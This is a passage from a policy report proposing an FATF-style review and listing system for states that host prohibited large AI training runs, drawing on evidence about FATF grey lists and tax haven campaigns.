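Few states could pass such a review today. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, in twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026. The sample includes the European Union but not the United States or China. They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 85, or 22 percent, were binding. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none.

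Only the EU and Korea use training compute to decide which models face extra duties, and their thresholds differ. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can contest this. Korea's threshold is 10^26, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. The draft treaty's limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of Korea's. The EU also allows training above its threshold if the developer assesses and manages the risks. A state could therefore copy the strictest law in the sample without banning any of the training runs that the treaty prohibits.

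Enforcement is also weak. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar body that can evaluate models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 56 percent do not specify how anyone would detect a breach. The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to test their models, but its detailed findings include a Korean provision that requires it.

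The UAE, one of the likelier hosts, has two specialised AI bodies with enforcement powers, one of them created in June 2026, but few rules for them to enforce. Schwab and colleagues found only two binding provisions there, both conditional prohibitions in the data protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai.

These findings cover only part of the checklist. The study did not look specifically for data centre registers or customer checks, and it excluded defence. Its sample did not include Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan. The study also recorded what the rules require, not what happens in practice, and the two can differ greatly. Japan, for example, has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". An assessor who read only statutes would therefore rate Japan too low.

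The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, used public information to assess 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification, and fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

Members would therefore have to agree on the standard and give states time to pass laws before rating them. But the risk of evasion may be highest just after the treaty takes effect. A sensible compromise would be to require the licensing law and the data centre register immediately and phase in the other four items.

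### Government experts or a permanent technical staff

FATF's use of government experts has advantages. It is cheap, the experts know how ministries and regulators work, and a government may accept criticism more readily from officials whose own country will face the same review. The experts also take home what they learn.

For AI, this approach has serious weaknesses. Few governments employ people who can tell from a data centre's records what its chips have been doing. Those who can may come from countries that compete with the reviewed state for data centre investment, which gives them a reason to judge it harshly. A 14-month review is also too slow to catch a training run that lasts a month.

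A permanent staff could compare chip shipments, bills and power use every month and ask for a visit when the records do not match. Trager and colleagues find that an independent secretariat seems to make international organisations more credible and effective. Their proposed organisation could also monitor companies for any state that asked, leaving penalties to that state. This would suit a government that wants to comply but has no inspectors. ICAO has given similar help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there, and ICAO later reported that the country had resolved a significant safety concern.

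Permanent inspectors might leak what they learn, or governments might use them to spy. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have obtained nuclear secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency. They would let each government supervise its own leading developers, but that fails when the government itself is under suspicion. It would be safer to limit what inspectors see. Bills, chip counts and meter readings can indicate the size of a training run without revealing the code or the weights.

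The two approaches can be combined. Permanent staff could collect and check the technical evidence, while government experts assess the law, hear the country's objections and propose the ratings. Regional bodies would need the same technical support. Nigeria, the only ECOWAS member among the twenty jurisdictions, has an AI bill but no AI law in force, so a West African review team would struggle to find assessors in the region who had enforced one.

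## Putting a state on the list and taking it off

After a bad review, FATF gives the government about a year to fix the worst problems before agreeing a plan with it and putting the state on a public list. The state therefore can't easily complain that it was listed without warning, but the whole process takes far longer than training an AI model.

### From a poor review to the grey list

In the procedures that FATF (2024) updated that October, and amended again in June 2026, the plenary refers a country to the International Co-operation Review Group if its review shows any of these results:

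- one of the two lowest ratings on at least 15 of the 40 recommendations
- one of those ratings on at least three of six core recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, freezing terrorists' assets, checking customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two rated low
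- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

The first test used to require 20 poor ratings, according to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, so the new round is stricter. A country also faces review if it belongs to neither FATF nor a regional body, or if it delays publication of its report.

Any member of FATF or a regional body can also nominate a country based on direct evidence, for example that its government has seriously weakened its laws or keeps refusing to help foreign investigators. If the plenary accepts the nomination, the country gets no observation period. Members rarely use this route. The best-known case is Pakistan, which FATF grey-listed in June 2018 at the request of the United States and removed in October 2022.

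The review group actively pursues only some of the countries that fail a test. Since October 2024 it has given priority to FATF members, countries that the World Bank classes as high-income, and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits), up from an earlier guide of $5 billion. The UN's least developed countries get priority only if FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and they can then have two years of observation. When FATF (2024) announced the change, it expected the number of low-capacity countries on its lists to fall by up to half in the new round. The other countries wait in a pool, and the group can call them at any time.

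An AI list would need different criteria for choosing which states to review first. A poor country with few bank deposits can still host a large data centre, but FATF's criteria would make it a low priority. The number of AI chips in a country, or the power supply to its data centres, would be a better guide.

A country under active review normally has 12 months to carry out the main actions its assessors recommended. If it has fully or largely done so, it leaves the process without being listed. Otherwise a regional panel called a Joint Group draws up an action plan with the government. FATF asks for a commitment from senior political leaders and then puts the country on the grey list.

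The Joint Groups meet three times a year, according to FATF's guide to listing (2025). A country usually reports to every second plenary, but must report to every one if it misses the deadlines for most of its plan. Once it has finished its plan, at least five members of the Joint Group visit to check that the reforms are working and that the government means to keep them. The plenary then decides whether to remove it from the list. By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories, publicly identified 112 and removed 85 of those after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit.

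If a government refuses to commit to a plan or falls too far behind, FATF can issue a stronger statement asking banks everywhere to make extra checks on business with the country. If that fails, FATF can call for countermeasures, which restrict that business. Countries subject to either measure make up the black list.

### The lists after October 2026

FATF removed four countries from the grey list on 30 October 2026 and added none, cutting it from 22 to 18. The table uses the listing dates in 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the meeting.

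| Removed in October 2026 | Listed | Months on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | 48 |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | 36 |
| Monaco | June 2024 | 28 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | 24 |

Besides these four, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, lists Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined the list in February 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined in June.

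The deadlines for ten items in Vietnam's action plan had all passed by the end of May 2025, 品傳媒 reports, and FATF has warned that it will consider its next step if it sees no tangible improvement by February 2027.

The black list still consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, but FATF asks countries to treat each one differently. *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta, sets out the requests. FATF asks countries to close any branches of North Korean banks on their territory, limit business with North Koreans and end correspondent relationships, through which banks make payments for each other across borders. It urges countermeasures against Iran, such as restrictions on opening branches of financial institutions in or from the country. It asks only for extra checks on Myanmar, in proportion to the risk, and wants humanitarian aid and money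 sent home by migrants to keep flowing.

FATF asks its members to take its findings on grey-listed countries into account when they judge risk. It does not ask for automatic extra checks on those countries, and it warns against cutting off whole classes of customers.

### How FATF's lists become law

Each government decides what a listing means for its own banks. In the European Union, the European Commission identifies "high-risk third countries" under Article 9 of the EU's 2015 anti-money-laundering directive. It does so in a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Banks and other regulated firms throughout the EU must then run extra checks on business involving those countries. The Commission draws mainly on FATF's two lists, so even a grey-listing can create a legal duty that FATF does not ask for.

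The Commission can also list countries that FATF has not. In 2026 it added Russia under a new category for those whose membership FATF has suspended, according to *EU Commission Delegated Acts on High-Risk Third Countries*, from Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU). The EU list excludes EU members, so Bulgaria never appeared on it during its three years on FATF's grey list.

Britain's method is simpler. Its regulations refer directly to FATF's black list, so when FATF changes the list, British firms' duties change without a new law. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June 2026 firms have had to make extra checks automatically only for countries on the black list. They must still make these checks wherever they judge the risk to be high. The US Treasury gives banks more discretion. After the October plenary, it told them to consider FATF's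 position when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

AI treaty members would do better to copy the British method and write the AI list into their export and banking laws in advance, so that a new entry could take effect everywhere on the same day. The European method is slow. The Commission decided to add Monaco to its list only in June 2025, a year after FATF had listed it. But under the British method governments would give up some control, and they would probably insist on a right to opt out in an emergency.

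### The list of 2000 to 2006

FATF's first public list worked differently. Between 2000 and 2006, FATF judged 47 jurisdictions, all outside its membership, against 25 criteria of its own and named 23 of them "non-cooperative countries and territories". The first fifteen, named in June 2000, included the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein, Nauru, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. Governments could comment on drafts, but they had no vote and FATF did not need their agreement.

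Many of the governments on that list soon passed new laws, and FATF removed the last country, Myanmar, in October 2006. But states that had played no part in writing the standard resented being judged by a group of mostly rich countries that did not put its own members through the same process. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which includes nearly every state, also disliked the method. In 2002 the IMF and the World Bank agreed to start assessing countries against FATF's recommendations on a trial basis, on the condition that FATF begin no new round of naming countries during the trial.

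The present process began in 2007 and applies to members as well as outsiders. In the action plan, the government itself makes a promise that FATF can hold it to. The process takes time, however, and a state that would never make such a promise, such as a haven that advertises its lax rules, could use the negotiations to delay. FATF responds to a refusal to commit with the stronger statement, so a government cannot avoid publicity by rejecting the plan.

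### Nine training runs in 28 months

Monaco was on the FATF grey list from June 2024 to October 2026. If a large training run takes three months, a host could complete nine in a row in that time. *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) reported that FATF gave Monaco's reforms a preliminary pass in June 2026. FATF removed the country only after an on-site visit and another plenary, which took four more months, longer than one training run.

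The comparison is a little unfair to FATF, because other countries can keep up the pressure throughout a long listing. Monaco also had to reform a whole financial system, whereas an AI action plan might have six items. The delay before listing is the bigger problem. The observation period adds 12 months to the 14-month review, and the review group then considers the results at the next plenary, about four months later. A government could therefore have 30 months between the start of a review and its listing, enough for ten three-month runs.

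Nomination avoids most of this delay but would often still be too slow, because the plenary meets only every four months. Suppose a three-month run starts on a random date and other states detect it after one month. There is a one in two chance that a plenary falls in the remaining two months. FATF also asks for nominations at least a month before the review group meets, which cuts the chance of listing the host during the run to one in four. If the run lasted only a month, the chance would be zero.

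FATF is trying a faster procedure for virtual assets such as cryptocurrency. In October 2026 it decided on a targeted review of countries with significant activity in these assets, 品傳媒 reports. It will choose the countries by objective criteria, speed up its follow-up, and publish the first results in June 2027 and the rest that October. Eight months is much shorter than 30, but it is still long enough to complete two large training runs and most of a third.

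### Faster ways to list an AI haven

Treaty members could keep FATF's full procedure for states with weak laws and add faster procedures for training runs already in progress. Every shortcut raises the risk of listing a state by mistake or missing one that should be listed.

**Provisional listing.** A permanent staff could list a state within days, with the entry expiring after 60 days unless members confirmed it. This could interrupt a training run before it finished. But if the listing is a mistake, lawful customers may leave at once and not come back when the entry lapses.

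False alarms could easily outnumber real cases. Suppose that monitors watch 200 large data centres, two of which are doing prohibited training runs, and that their test is right 95 percent of the time. It will probably catch both offenders, but it will also flag about ten innocent sites, so five out of six alarms will be false. Requiring a second, independent test of the same quality would reduce the share of false alarms to about one in five. Provisional listing should therefore require two unrelated kinds of evidence, such as network activity and billing records, although monitors would then miss an offender who hid either one.

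**Members could create a fast track for a detected run.** They could give the host government a few days to explain the evidence and admit inspectors, then vote within two weeks. The state would get a hearing and would only be asked to stop that run at that site. But a government may refuse entry to protect a military secret or a lawful customer's code, and members could mistake the refusal for guilt. The evidence may also come from a rival's intelligence service, which might be mistaken, dishonest or unwilling to reveal its sources. A guilty host could pause the run, show inspectors an ordinary workload and resume after they leave.

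The treaty could provide for a state to be listed automatically, without a vote, if, for example, it refused an inspection for 14 days or failed to register a data centre above a certain size. FATF comes close to this when it reviews any country that delays its own evaluation report. An automatic trigger gives the state's allies no chance to protect it. But triggers based on paperwork rather than conduct work badly, because they treat a state whose poorly funded ministry misses a deadline the same as a haven. A careful host would also keep each data centre just below the size threshold.

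It would probably be best to list a state automatically if it refuses inspectors, and provisionally if a run is detected there, with the two-week vote to confirm or cancel the provisional listing. A refusal is easy to establish, and the state can end the listing by letting the inspectors in. Weak laws can go through the slower process, since helping a government write and enforce a good law takes months anyway.

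If a state could leave the list the day it shut a site down, it could sell one run, keep the money and reform afterwards. A minimum period on the list after a completed run would discourage this. But members should cancel a mistaken listing at once and announce the correction as widely as the original entry.

### How listing goes wrong

Nominations and removals also need consensus, so a few members can protect a friend or keep a rival on the list. In July 2021 India's foreign minister told party colleagues that his government had helped keep Pakistan on the grey list. By then Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its 2018 action plan, and FATF had just given it a second plan based on a later review. The case shows how easily a listed country can believe that politics decided the result, but it does not prove that politics did, because the remaining gaps were real.

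FATF limits a single member's power to block a proposal. Once a Joint Group agrees on one, the plenary can change it only by consensus. Members of the World Trade Organization go further and adopt a dispute panel's ruling unless they all agree not to or one side appeals. An AI body could likewise require consensus to overturn its technical staff's recommendations, both for listing a state and for removing one.

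Repeated extensions can also weaken a deadline. In October 2025 FATF said it would consider countermeasures against Myanmar if it saw no further progress by February 2026, according to FIAU's *FATF Public Statements* (2025). A later notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) gave the deadline as June 2026, and after the October 2026 plenary it was February 2027. Some progress may have justified each extension. But a government that expects more time has less reason to hurry, and an AI host could use each extension to finish another run.

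A government may also pass laws mainly to satisfy inspectors. In January 2026, Iran told FATF that it had ratified two UN conventions, against organised crime and terrorist financing, but FATF considered its reservations too broad. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on large training runs that exempts a special zone. FATF guards against reforms that exist only on paper by counting only laws already in force, visiting a country before taking it off the list, and reopening the case if the country later weakens its system. For AI, the visit would be the weakest of these protections, because an operator can pause a training run more easily than a bank can hide years of transactions. Inspectors would therefore need records covering the months before they arrived.

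The most serious failing is that the largest economies escape listing. FATF has never put the United States or China on its grey list. The 2024 criteria do direct more attention to rich countries, and Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, wanted to hold the most developed ones particularly accountable, according to Bloomberg's *Dirty money watchdog signals greater scrutiny of wealthy nations* (2024). Tom Keatinge of the London think tank RUSI argued that FATF should also apply higher standards to the financial centres through which illicit money still flows, as quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). FATF has listed Monaco and Kuwait, so wealth alone does not protect a country, but neither country has much power over other members.

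This would matter more for AI than for money laundering, because the United States and China lead the field. If either joined the treaty and then ignored it, its allies could block a listing, and a list that named only small states would look like a way to keep them out of the industry. Members could at least publish every assessment in full before any vote on listing. Allies could still block the listing, but other governments, lenders and chip suppliers could act on the findings, as the EU did when it listed Russia without waiting for FATF.

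## What FATF listing has done to laws and to money

Researchers have had more than two decades to study how FATF listing affects a country's laws, its finances and crime. A listing could have one of these effects without the others. There is good evidence that listed countries change their laws, but the evidence on whether they lose money is disputed, and there is little evidence on whether listing reduces crime.

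### Listed countries passed new laws

The best figures are for laws that make it a crime to finance terrorism. Fewer than ten countries had one in 2001, according to a talk Julia Morse gave on her book about FATF. Governments passed new laws after the September 11 attacks that year, but many of these had large gaps, and in 2009 only about 20 countries had a strong one. FATF began its present system of listing in February 2010. By about 2015, more than 100 countries had a strong law.

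Morse also found that almost all listed countries adopted a strong law within five years, while an unlisted country had about a one in four chance of doing so. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about a fifth of those it never listed. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, took longer than some of the countries it did.

The comparison is imperfect because FATF lists countries with poor laws, which have more to change. FATF also tells each one which laws to pass and sends people to check. Morse's figures are good evidence that the whole process works, but we can't tell from them how much is due to fear of losing money and how much to close supervision. The countries that reformed fastest were those for which cross-border banking mattered most, which favours the money explanation.

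Few governments have held out. *Julia C. Morse's "The Bankers' Blacklist"* (2022), an extract from her book, notes that for nearly five years after February 2016, FATF's public statement on the worst cases listed only Iran and North Korea. The basic laws are now almost universal. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 percent of states fully or largely meet FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime.

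Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, studied FATF's reviews instead of its lists. They converted the ratings of nearly 200 countries into scores from 1 to 4. The average score for technical compliance rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years after a review, but by only 0.07 in the roughly seven years before the next one. Over 85 percent of the improvement therefore came in those first three years, when countries improved more than ten times as fast per year as they did later. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because FATF revised its standards between the two rounds of reviews, so a country could have kept improving without raising its score.

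If an AI agreement reviewed each state once a decade, states would probably reform in a burst and then change little for years, which is another reason to have permanent staff. Fracassi and colleagues also found that a doubling of income per person was associated with a score 0.16 to 0.27 points higher, probably because inspectors and record systems cost money.

### Why banks act on the list

FATF cannot give banks orders, but national regulators require banks to identify their customers and examine risky ones more closely, and they fine banks that don't. Morse puts these fines at close to $2 billion in 2021, and Standard Chartered once paid $1.1 billion for failures over money laundering and sanctions. The rules leave banks to decide which customers are risky. A customer's country is easy to check, and FATF, which regulators respect, already lists risky countries.

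*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes how FATF listing affects international payments. Software handles most of these payments without human review. When FATF publishes its list, many banks update the country ratings in that software, which then sends more payments to staff for checking. The checks add delay and expense, and a bank that earns little from a country may stop doing business there.

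Morse points out that when local banks press their government to reform, they are asking for stricter regulation of themselves, which is unusual for any industry.

### How much money listed countries lose

If this account is right, less money should flow into a country after FATF lists it. Morse tested this in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and found a large fall in cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of lending between banks in different countries. Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance repeated her analysis in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024 and concluded that the result depended on which countries she had data for. In the IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold found a large fall in total foreign investment and lending. Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller fall.

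| Study | Countries | Measure | Change after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse (2019) | 49, of which 10 listed | Cross-border bank liabilities | Down about 15 percent |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) | 135, of which 47 listed | Cross-border bank liabilities | Down about 3 percent, which could be chance |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81, of which 28 listed | All capital inflows | Down 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP |
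| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, of which 45 listed | Bank and capital inflows | Down 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP |

Morse's model controlled for economic conditions such as inflation and government debt. Many countries lacked some of these figures, which left her with 656 observations, each covering one country in one quarter. Case-Ruchala and Nance reproduced her result with the same observations, and it barely changed when they removed the economic variables. Removing those variables also let them include countries with missing figures. This raised the total to 2,680 observations, and most of the effect disappeared.

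They then extended the data to 2020 and used a newer method that estimates the effect separately for countries listed at different times. They found no clear effect on bank liabilities, purchases of shares and bonds, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. But this second test can't rule out Morse's 15 percent, because its margin of error for quarterly bank liabilities runs from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 26 percent. The test on 2,680 observations is more informative, because its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 6 percent, though it did not adjust for economic conditions in each country.

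Kida and Paetzold used double-selection lasso, in which an algorithm chooses what to control for. From 2,842 candidate variables, it kept those that helped to predict either capital inflows or a listing, since a variable linked to both could create a false effect. They measured inflows from three quarters before each listing to three quarters after it. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, their estimate implies a drop in inflows of about $1.9 billion each quarter. The estimated drop is larger when the period is longer, rising from 4.8 percent of quarterly GDP with one quarter on either side to 8.2 percent with four. The estimate rests on few cases, since quarters near a listing made up only 0.7 percent of the data.

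Lagarda and Verastegui used the same technique and a more flexible one, and also tested timing. If listing itself reduces inflows, they should drop suddenly in the quarter when FATF publishes the list. They found a drop of about 1.3 percent of quarterly GDP for bank inflows and 1.4 percent for capital inflows. The drop disappeared when they reran the test as if the listings had happened on other FATF publication dates.

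In the same $100 billion economy, their range of 1.3 to 2.6 percent comes to $325 million to $650 million a quarter. They put the total effect over a year, including money that leaves, at 0.65 to 1.1 percent of GDP. This is not the same as losing that much income, because some of the missing money would have been loans that the country had to repay. They found that only 40 to 70 percent of the loss came back when FATF removed a country from the list, and they think this is because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

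### Why the estimates disagree

The studies cover different countries. Only ten listed countries had complete data in Morse's model, so a few unusual ones could have produced the result. Kida and Paetzold looked almost entirely at emerging and developing economies, where the effect seems strongest. In Lagarda and Verastegui's data, bank inflows fell by 2.1 percent of quarterly GDP in such economies and by 0.9 percent in advanced ones.

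They also measure different things. Bank liabilities are the total outstanding at one time, while inflows are the new money arriving in a quarter. Suppose the $100 billion economy has $20 billion of cross-border bank liabilities and its inflows fall by 2 percent of quarterly GDP, or $500 million. Its liabilities would shrink by only 2.5 percent, which is easy to miss. If the fall continued for a year, they would shrink by 10 percent, and Case-Ruchala and Nance would probably have noticed. Both sides could therefore be right if the loss is real but short. Kida and Paetzold's graphs support this explanation, since they show inflows recovering soon after the initial drop. The partial recovery after removal from the list fits it less well, because it suggests that much of the loss lasts until then.

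The choice of controls also affects the results. Lagarda and Verastegui found a significant effect on bank inflows only after they added economic variables, which may explain why earlier studies with few controls found none. Oddly, US interest rates were among the variables that made the difference, though the model should already account for them because it allows for anything that affects all countries in the same quarter. Part of the change may come from countries dropping out of the sample as the model requires more data, the same problem that Case-Ruchala and Nance found in Morse's work.

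Evidence from payments is more direct. Kida and Paetzold describe a 2016 study by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who counted messages on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The number of payments sent to a country fell by 7 to 10 percent after FATF listed it, while the number sent from it did not change consistently. This is consistent with foreign banks becoming more cautious.

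Listing probably causes a modest fall in inflows to emerging economies that rely on foreign banks. The 15 percent and 7.6 percent estimates look too high. Some money may also have moved to channels these studies do not cover, such as cryptocurrency and informal transfers.

Reform itself has economic effects. Fracassi and colleagues compared countries under review with similar countries that were not. Trade fell by 3.7 percent on average over the four years after a review, probably because stricter checks add costs, but foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent. A government considering an AI law would want to know whether the law might also attract investment.

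### Fear of the list

Case-Ruchala and Nance also asked why banks might ignore FATF's list. The compliance specialists they interviewed described many competing lists. One bank officer quoted in earlier research had 35 pages of list titles, twelve to a page. Banks also buy detailed profiles of individual customers, which are more informative than a country's name. A standard questionnaire from a group of thirteen global banks has 107 questions, and none is about countries on FATF's list. The interviews were few and nearly all with Western firms, but those are the firms that would have to cut off the money.

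Yet governments behave as if being listed did serious harm. They rush laws through parliament and hire consultants to prepare for reviews. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth": people believe in the list's power because the process looks technical and rigorous, and hardly anyone checks whether the harm follows. They compare the list to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, which other governments treat as if it controlled the oil price.

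"Myth" may be too strong a word, because a few countries can suffer very large losses even when the average loss is small, and a finance minister may sensibly fear that theirs will be one of them. Every grey-listed country also faces the threat of the black list. And if governments reform quickly because they are afraid, the worst harm never happens, so it doesn't appear in the data.

A new AI list would have no such reputation. Officials would have no stories of ruined banks to repeat to their ministers, and they would watch what happened to the first state listed. If that state kept its chips, loans and customers, the next one would take the list less seriously. Members should therefore decide on penalties they are willing and able to carry out before they publish the first name.

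Fear of being listed also works best on a government that has little to gain by resisting. If an AI listing hurt a $20 billion economy as much as Lagarda and Verastegui estimate FATF's list does, that economy would lose $130 million to $220 million of capital a year. A 5 percent levy on the rent from a 100 MW data center with newer chips would bring in about $120 million. Since not all of the lost capital would be lost income, a small state could reasonably decide to keep the data center.

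Case-Ruchala and Nance cite earlier studies in which money flowed into some countries after they were listed, perhaps from people looking for weak rules. Developers could likewise use an AI list to find a host. Members would need to restrict the supply of chips to a state when they list it, or the listing could bring it more business.

### More laundering cases, but no measurable fall in crime

Fracassi and colleagues found that countries under review detected 31 percent more money laundering cases than similar countries that were not under review. Banks may have become better at spotting suspicious payments, or prosecutors may have worked harder because FATF was watching. The study concerns reviews, so it does not show whether listing has any further effect.

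The researchers found no measurable change in the crimes that produce dirty money. They looked at corruption, bribery and fraud cases, at drug prices, overdoses and treatment, and at human trafficking prosecutions and victims. They warn against concluding that the rules don't work. Crime data are poor, and four years may be too short for criminals to change their habits. Better detection can also raise the number of recorded crimes, offsetting any drop from deterrence. And criminals may move their money to a country with weaker rules.

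Terrorism is a little easier to measure, because researchers can count attacks. Morse says that countries with thorough laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks. She calls this a correlation, because a government that passes such a law is probably taking other precautions. Al-Jarani argues in a law review article that the rules do little against terrorists who pay for their own attacks or use hawala, an informal system for sending money through trusted brokers.

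Banks' performance is another reason for doubt. Nershi describes field experiments in which banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

An AI agreement meant to prevent prohibited training runs could have the same trouble. More licence applications and prosecutions would show that officials were active, but the runs might only have moved from listed states to unlisted ones. Members would do better to judge the list by how many of the world's advanced chips they can account for worldwide. That measure would still miss misuse of registered chips, but it would be harder to improve by moving chips or runs to another country.

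### Who pushed for reform in the Philippines and Nauru

The Philippines has gone through the process several times. It passed an anti-money-laundering act in 2001, after appearing on FATF's first list, and a law on terrorist financing in 2012. The Inquirer's *FATF's 'gray list'* reports that the 2001 act left out casinos, whose defenders said the checks would reduce the casinos' profits and contributions to social causes. Congress extended the law to casinos only in 2017, under pressure from FATF.

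Reformers' best argument was that millions of Filipino families depend on money from relatives overseas, and extra checks make it slower and more expensive to send. Morse found that the industry that transfers this money was an important advocate of reform. Her data also show that FATF's present system had little effect on bank lending to the Philippines in its first years. Lending dropped sharply later, when FATF threatened a more serious listing.

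President Rodrigo Duterte signed a stronger anti-money-laundering law in January 2021, but FATF grey-listed the Philippines that June. According to Manila Bulletin's *Poe seeks AMLC explanation as PH lands anew in dirty money watchlist*, Senator Grace Poe demanded a written report from the Anti-Money Laundering Council and argued that reform would protect overseas workers' earnings. The Philippine Department of Finance made a similar argument in *Philippines Moves Closer to FATF Greylist Exit* (2024), which promised faster and cheaper remittances. By then the government had dealt with all 18 items in its action plan.

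Passing laws was not enough to get the Philippines off FATF's grey list, because several agencies had to enforce them. In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, the Philippine central bank said it was critical that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. made leaving the list a priority and that his executive secretary steered the work. The central bank also said that the listing had reduced the country's access to global markets and that officials feared being moved to the black list. FATF removed the country in February 2025, and Manila Bulletin's *Philippines removed from global money laundering watchlist* (2025) reported that foreign banks that had left might return.

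The pressure may not have lasted. A year later the central bank's governor, Eli Remolona, admitted the Philippines could be listed again, according to Manila Bulletin's *Grey list comeback* (2026). Chan's *PHL at risk of 'dirty money' list return amid corruption mess* linked the risk to a corruption scandal that exposed possible gaps in monitoring illicit money.

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, is closer to a deliberate AI haven. It sold licences to offshore banks that did no real business there, so the government profited from the weak rules. Nauru was also on FATF's first list. Morse cites it as one of the rare countries that lost access to banks altogether, and its government eventually complied, though reluctantly.

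Listing was not the only cause of reform. Case-Ruchala and Nance point out that the United States imposed its own embargo on Nauru, which most listed countries never face. In the Philippines, a large industry and millions of voters stood to gain from reform. Nauru had no comparable group, so outsiders had to make the business worthless to the government.

A state that hosts AI developers might resemble either country. If its exporters, banks and ordinary cloud companies would suffer from a listing, they could press the government to close one prohibited site. Members should choose penalties that these groups would notice and state which reform would end them. If a state has little other trade and owns the data centre, it will have few such groups, and members will probably need to cut off the site's supplies.

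### Who would act on an AI list

FATF could rely on banks that were already checking their customers against lists. An AI list would need chip sellers, cloud companies or insurers to do the same.

Chip sellers have the most power over a host, but they have more to lose than banks do by leaving. Morse notes that banks leave listed countries partly because they earn little there. A new 100 MW site might spend more than $3 billion on computing equipment, and no seller would give up that order because of a warning. Members would have to ban the sale and set fines larger than the profit. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so enforcing the ban would take far fewer inspectors than supervising thousands of banks.

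Cloud companies could refuse customers from a listed state, but the main danger is a developer from elsewhere who rents chips inside that state. The local cloud company may be complicit, so foreign cloud companies would need to stop leasing it space or supplying it with software. To know whether they were dealing with it, they would have to find out who was behind any shell companies they served.

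A rule against insuring unregistered data centres in listed states could stop construction of large sites early, because lenders are unlikely to put $4 billion into a site that nobody will insure. The rule would do little about a thousand chips in an existing building, because the owner could accept the risk of going uninsured.

Members could save time by adding the AI list to the software that exporters and banks already use to check for sanctions. Morse observes that companies that leave a country under pressure may refuse to return after governments lift sanctions, so members should also plan how to reverse the effects of listing. When a state leaves the list, members should tell companies clearly that they may trade with it again.

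## Choosing penalties in the light of the tax haven campaigns

Since 1998, rich countries have pressured tax havens in several ways, from public lists to taxes on foreign banks. These campaigns are a useful guide to penalties for AI havens, because many tax havens sold their lax rules as a service and knew what they would lose by changing them. Banks also record where money goes, so economists have measured some of the results.

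### The OECD's list of 2000

The OECD began its campaign with a report in 1998. The report defined a tax haven as a place that charges little or no tax on mobile business such as finance and either keeps its rules secret, does not share information with foreign tax authorities, or lets foreigners set up companies that do no real business there. The OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000) reviewed 47 places and named 35 as havens. It left out six that had already promised to reform, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands.

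The list of 35 carried no penalties. Any haven on it that had not promised to reform by 31 July 2001 would go on a second list, of uncooperative havens. OECD members could then act together against it, each choosing its own measures. They could tax payments to the haven, refuse tax deductions for business done there, audit its users more often or end their tax treaties with it.

The United States supported the plan at first. It co-chaired the forum that drew up the list, and in a June 2000 press release Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers encouraged all countries to follow the OECD's example. But in May 2001 the next administration's Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, publicly criticised the project, and Taylor (2001) reported that the EU's tax commissioner regretted the American decision to pull out.

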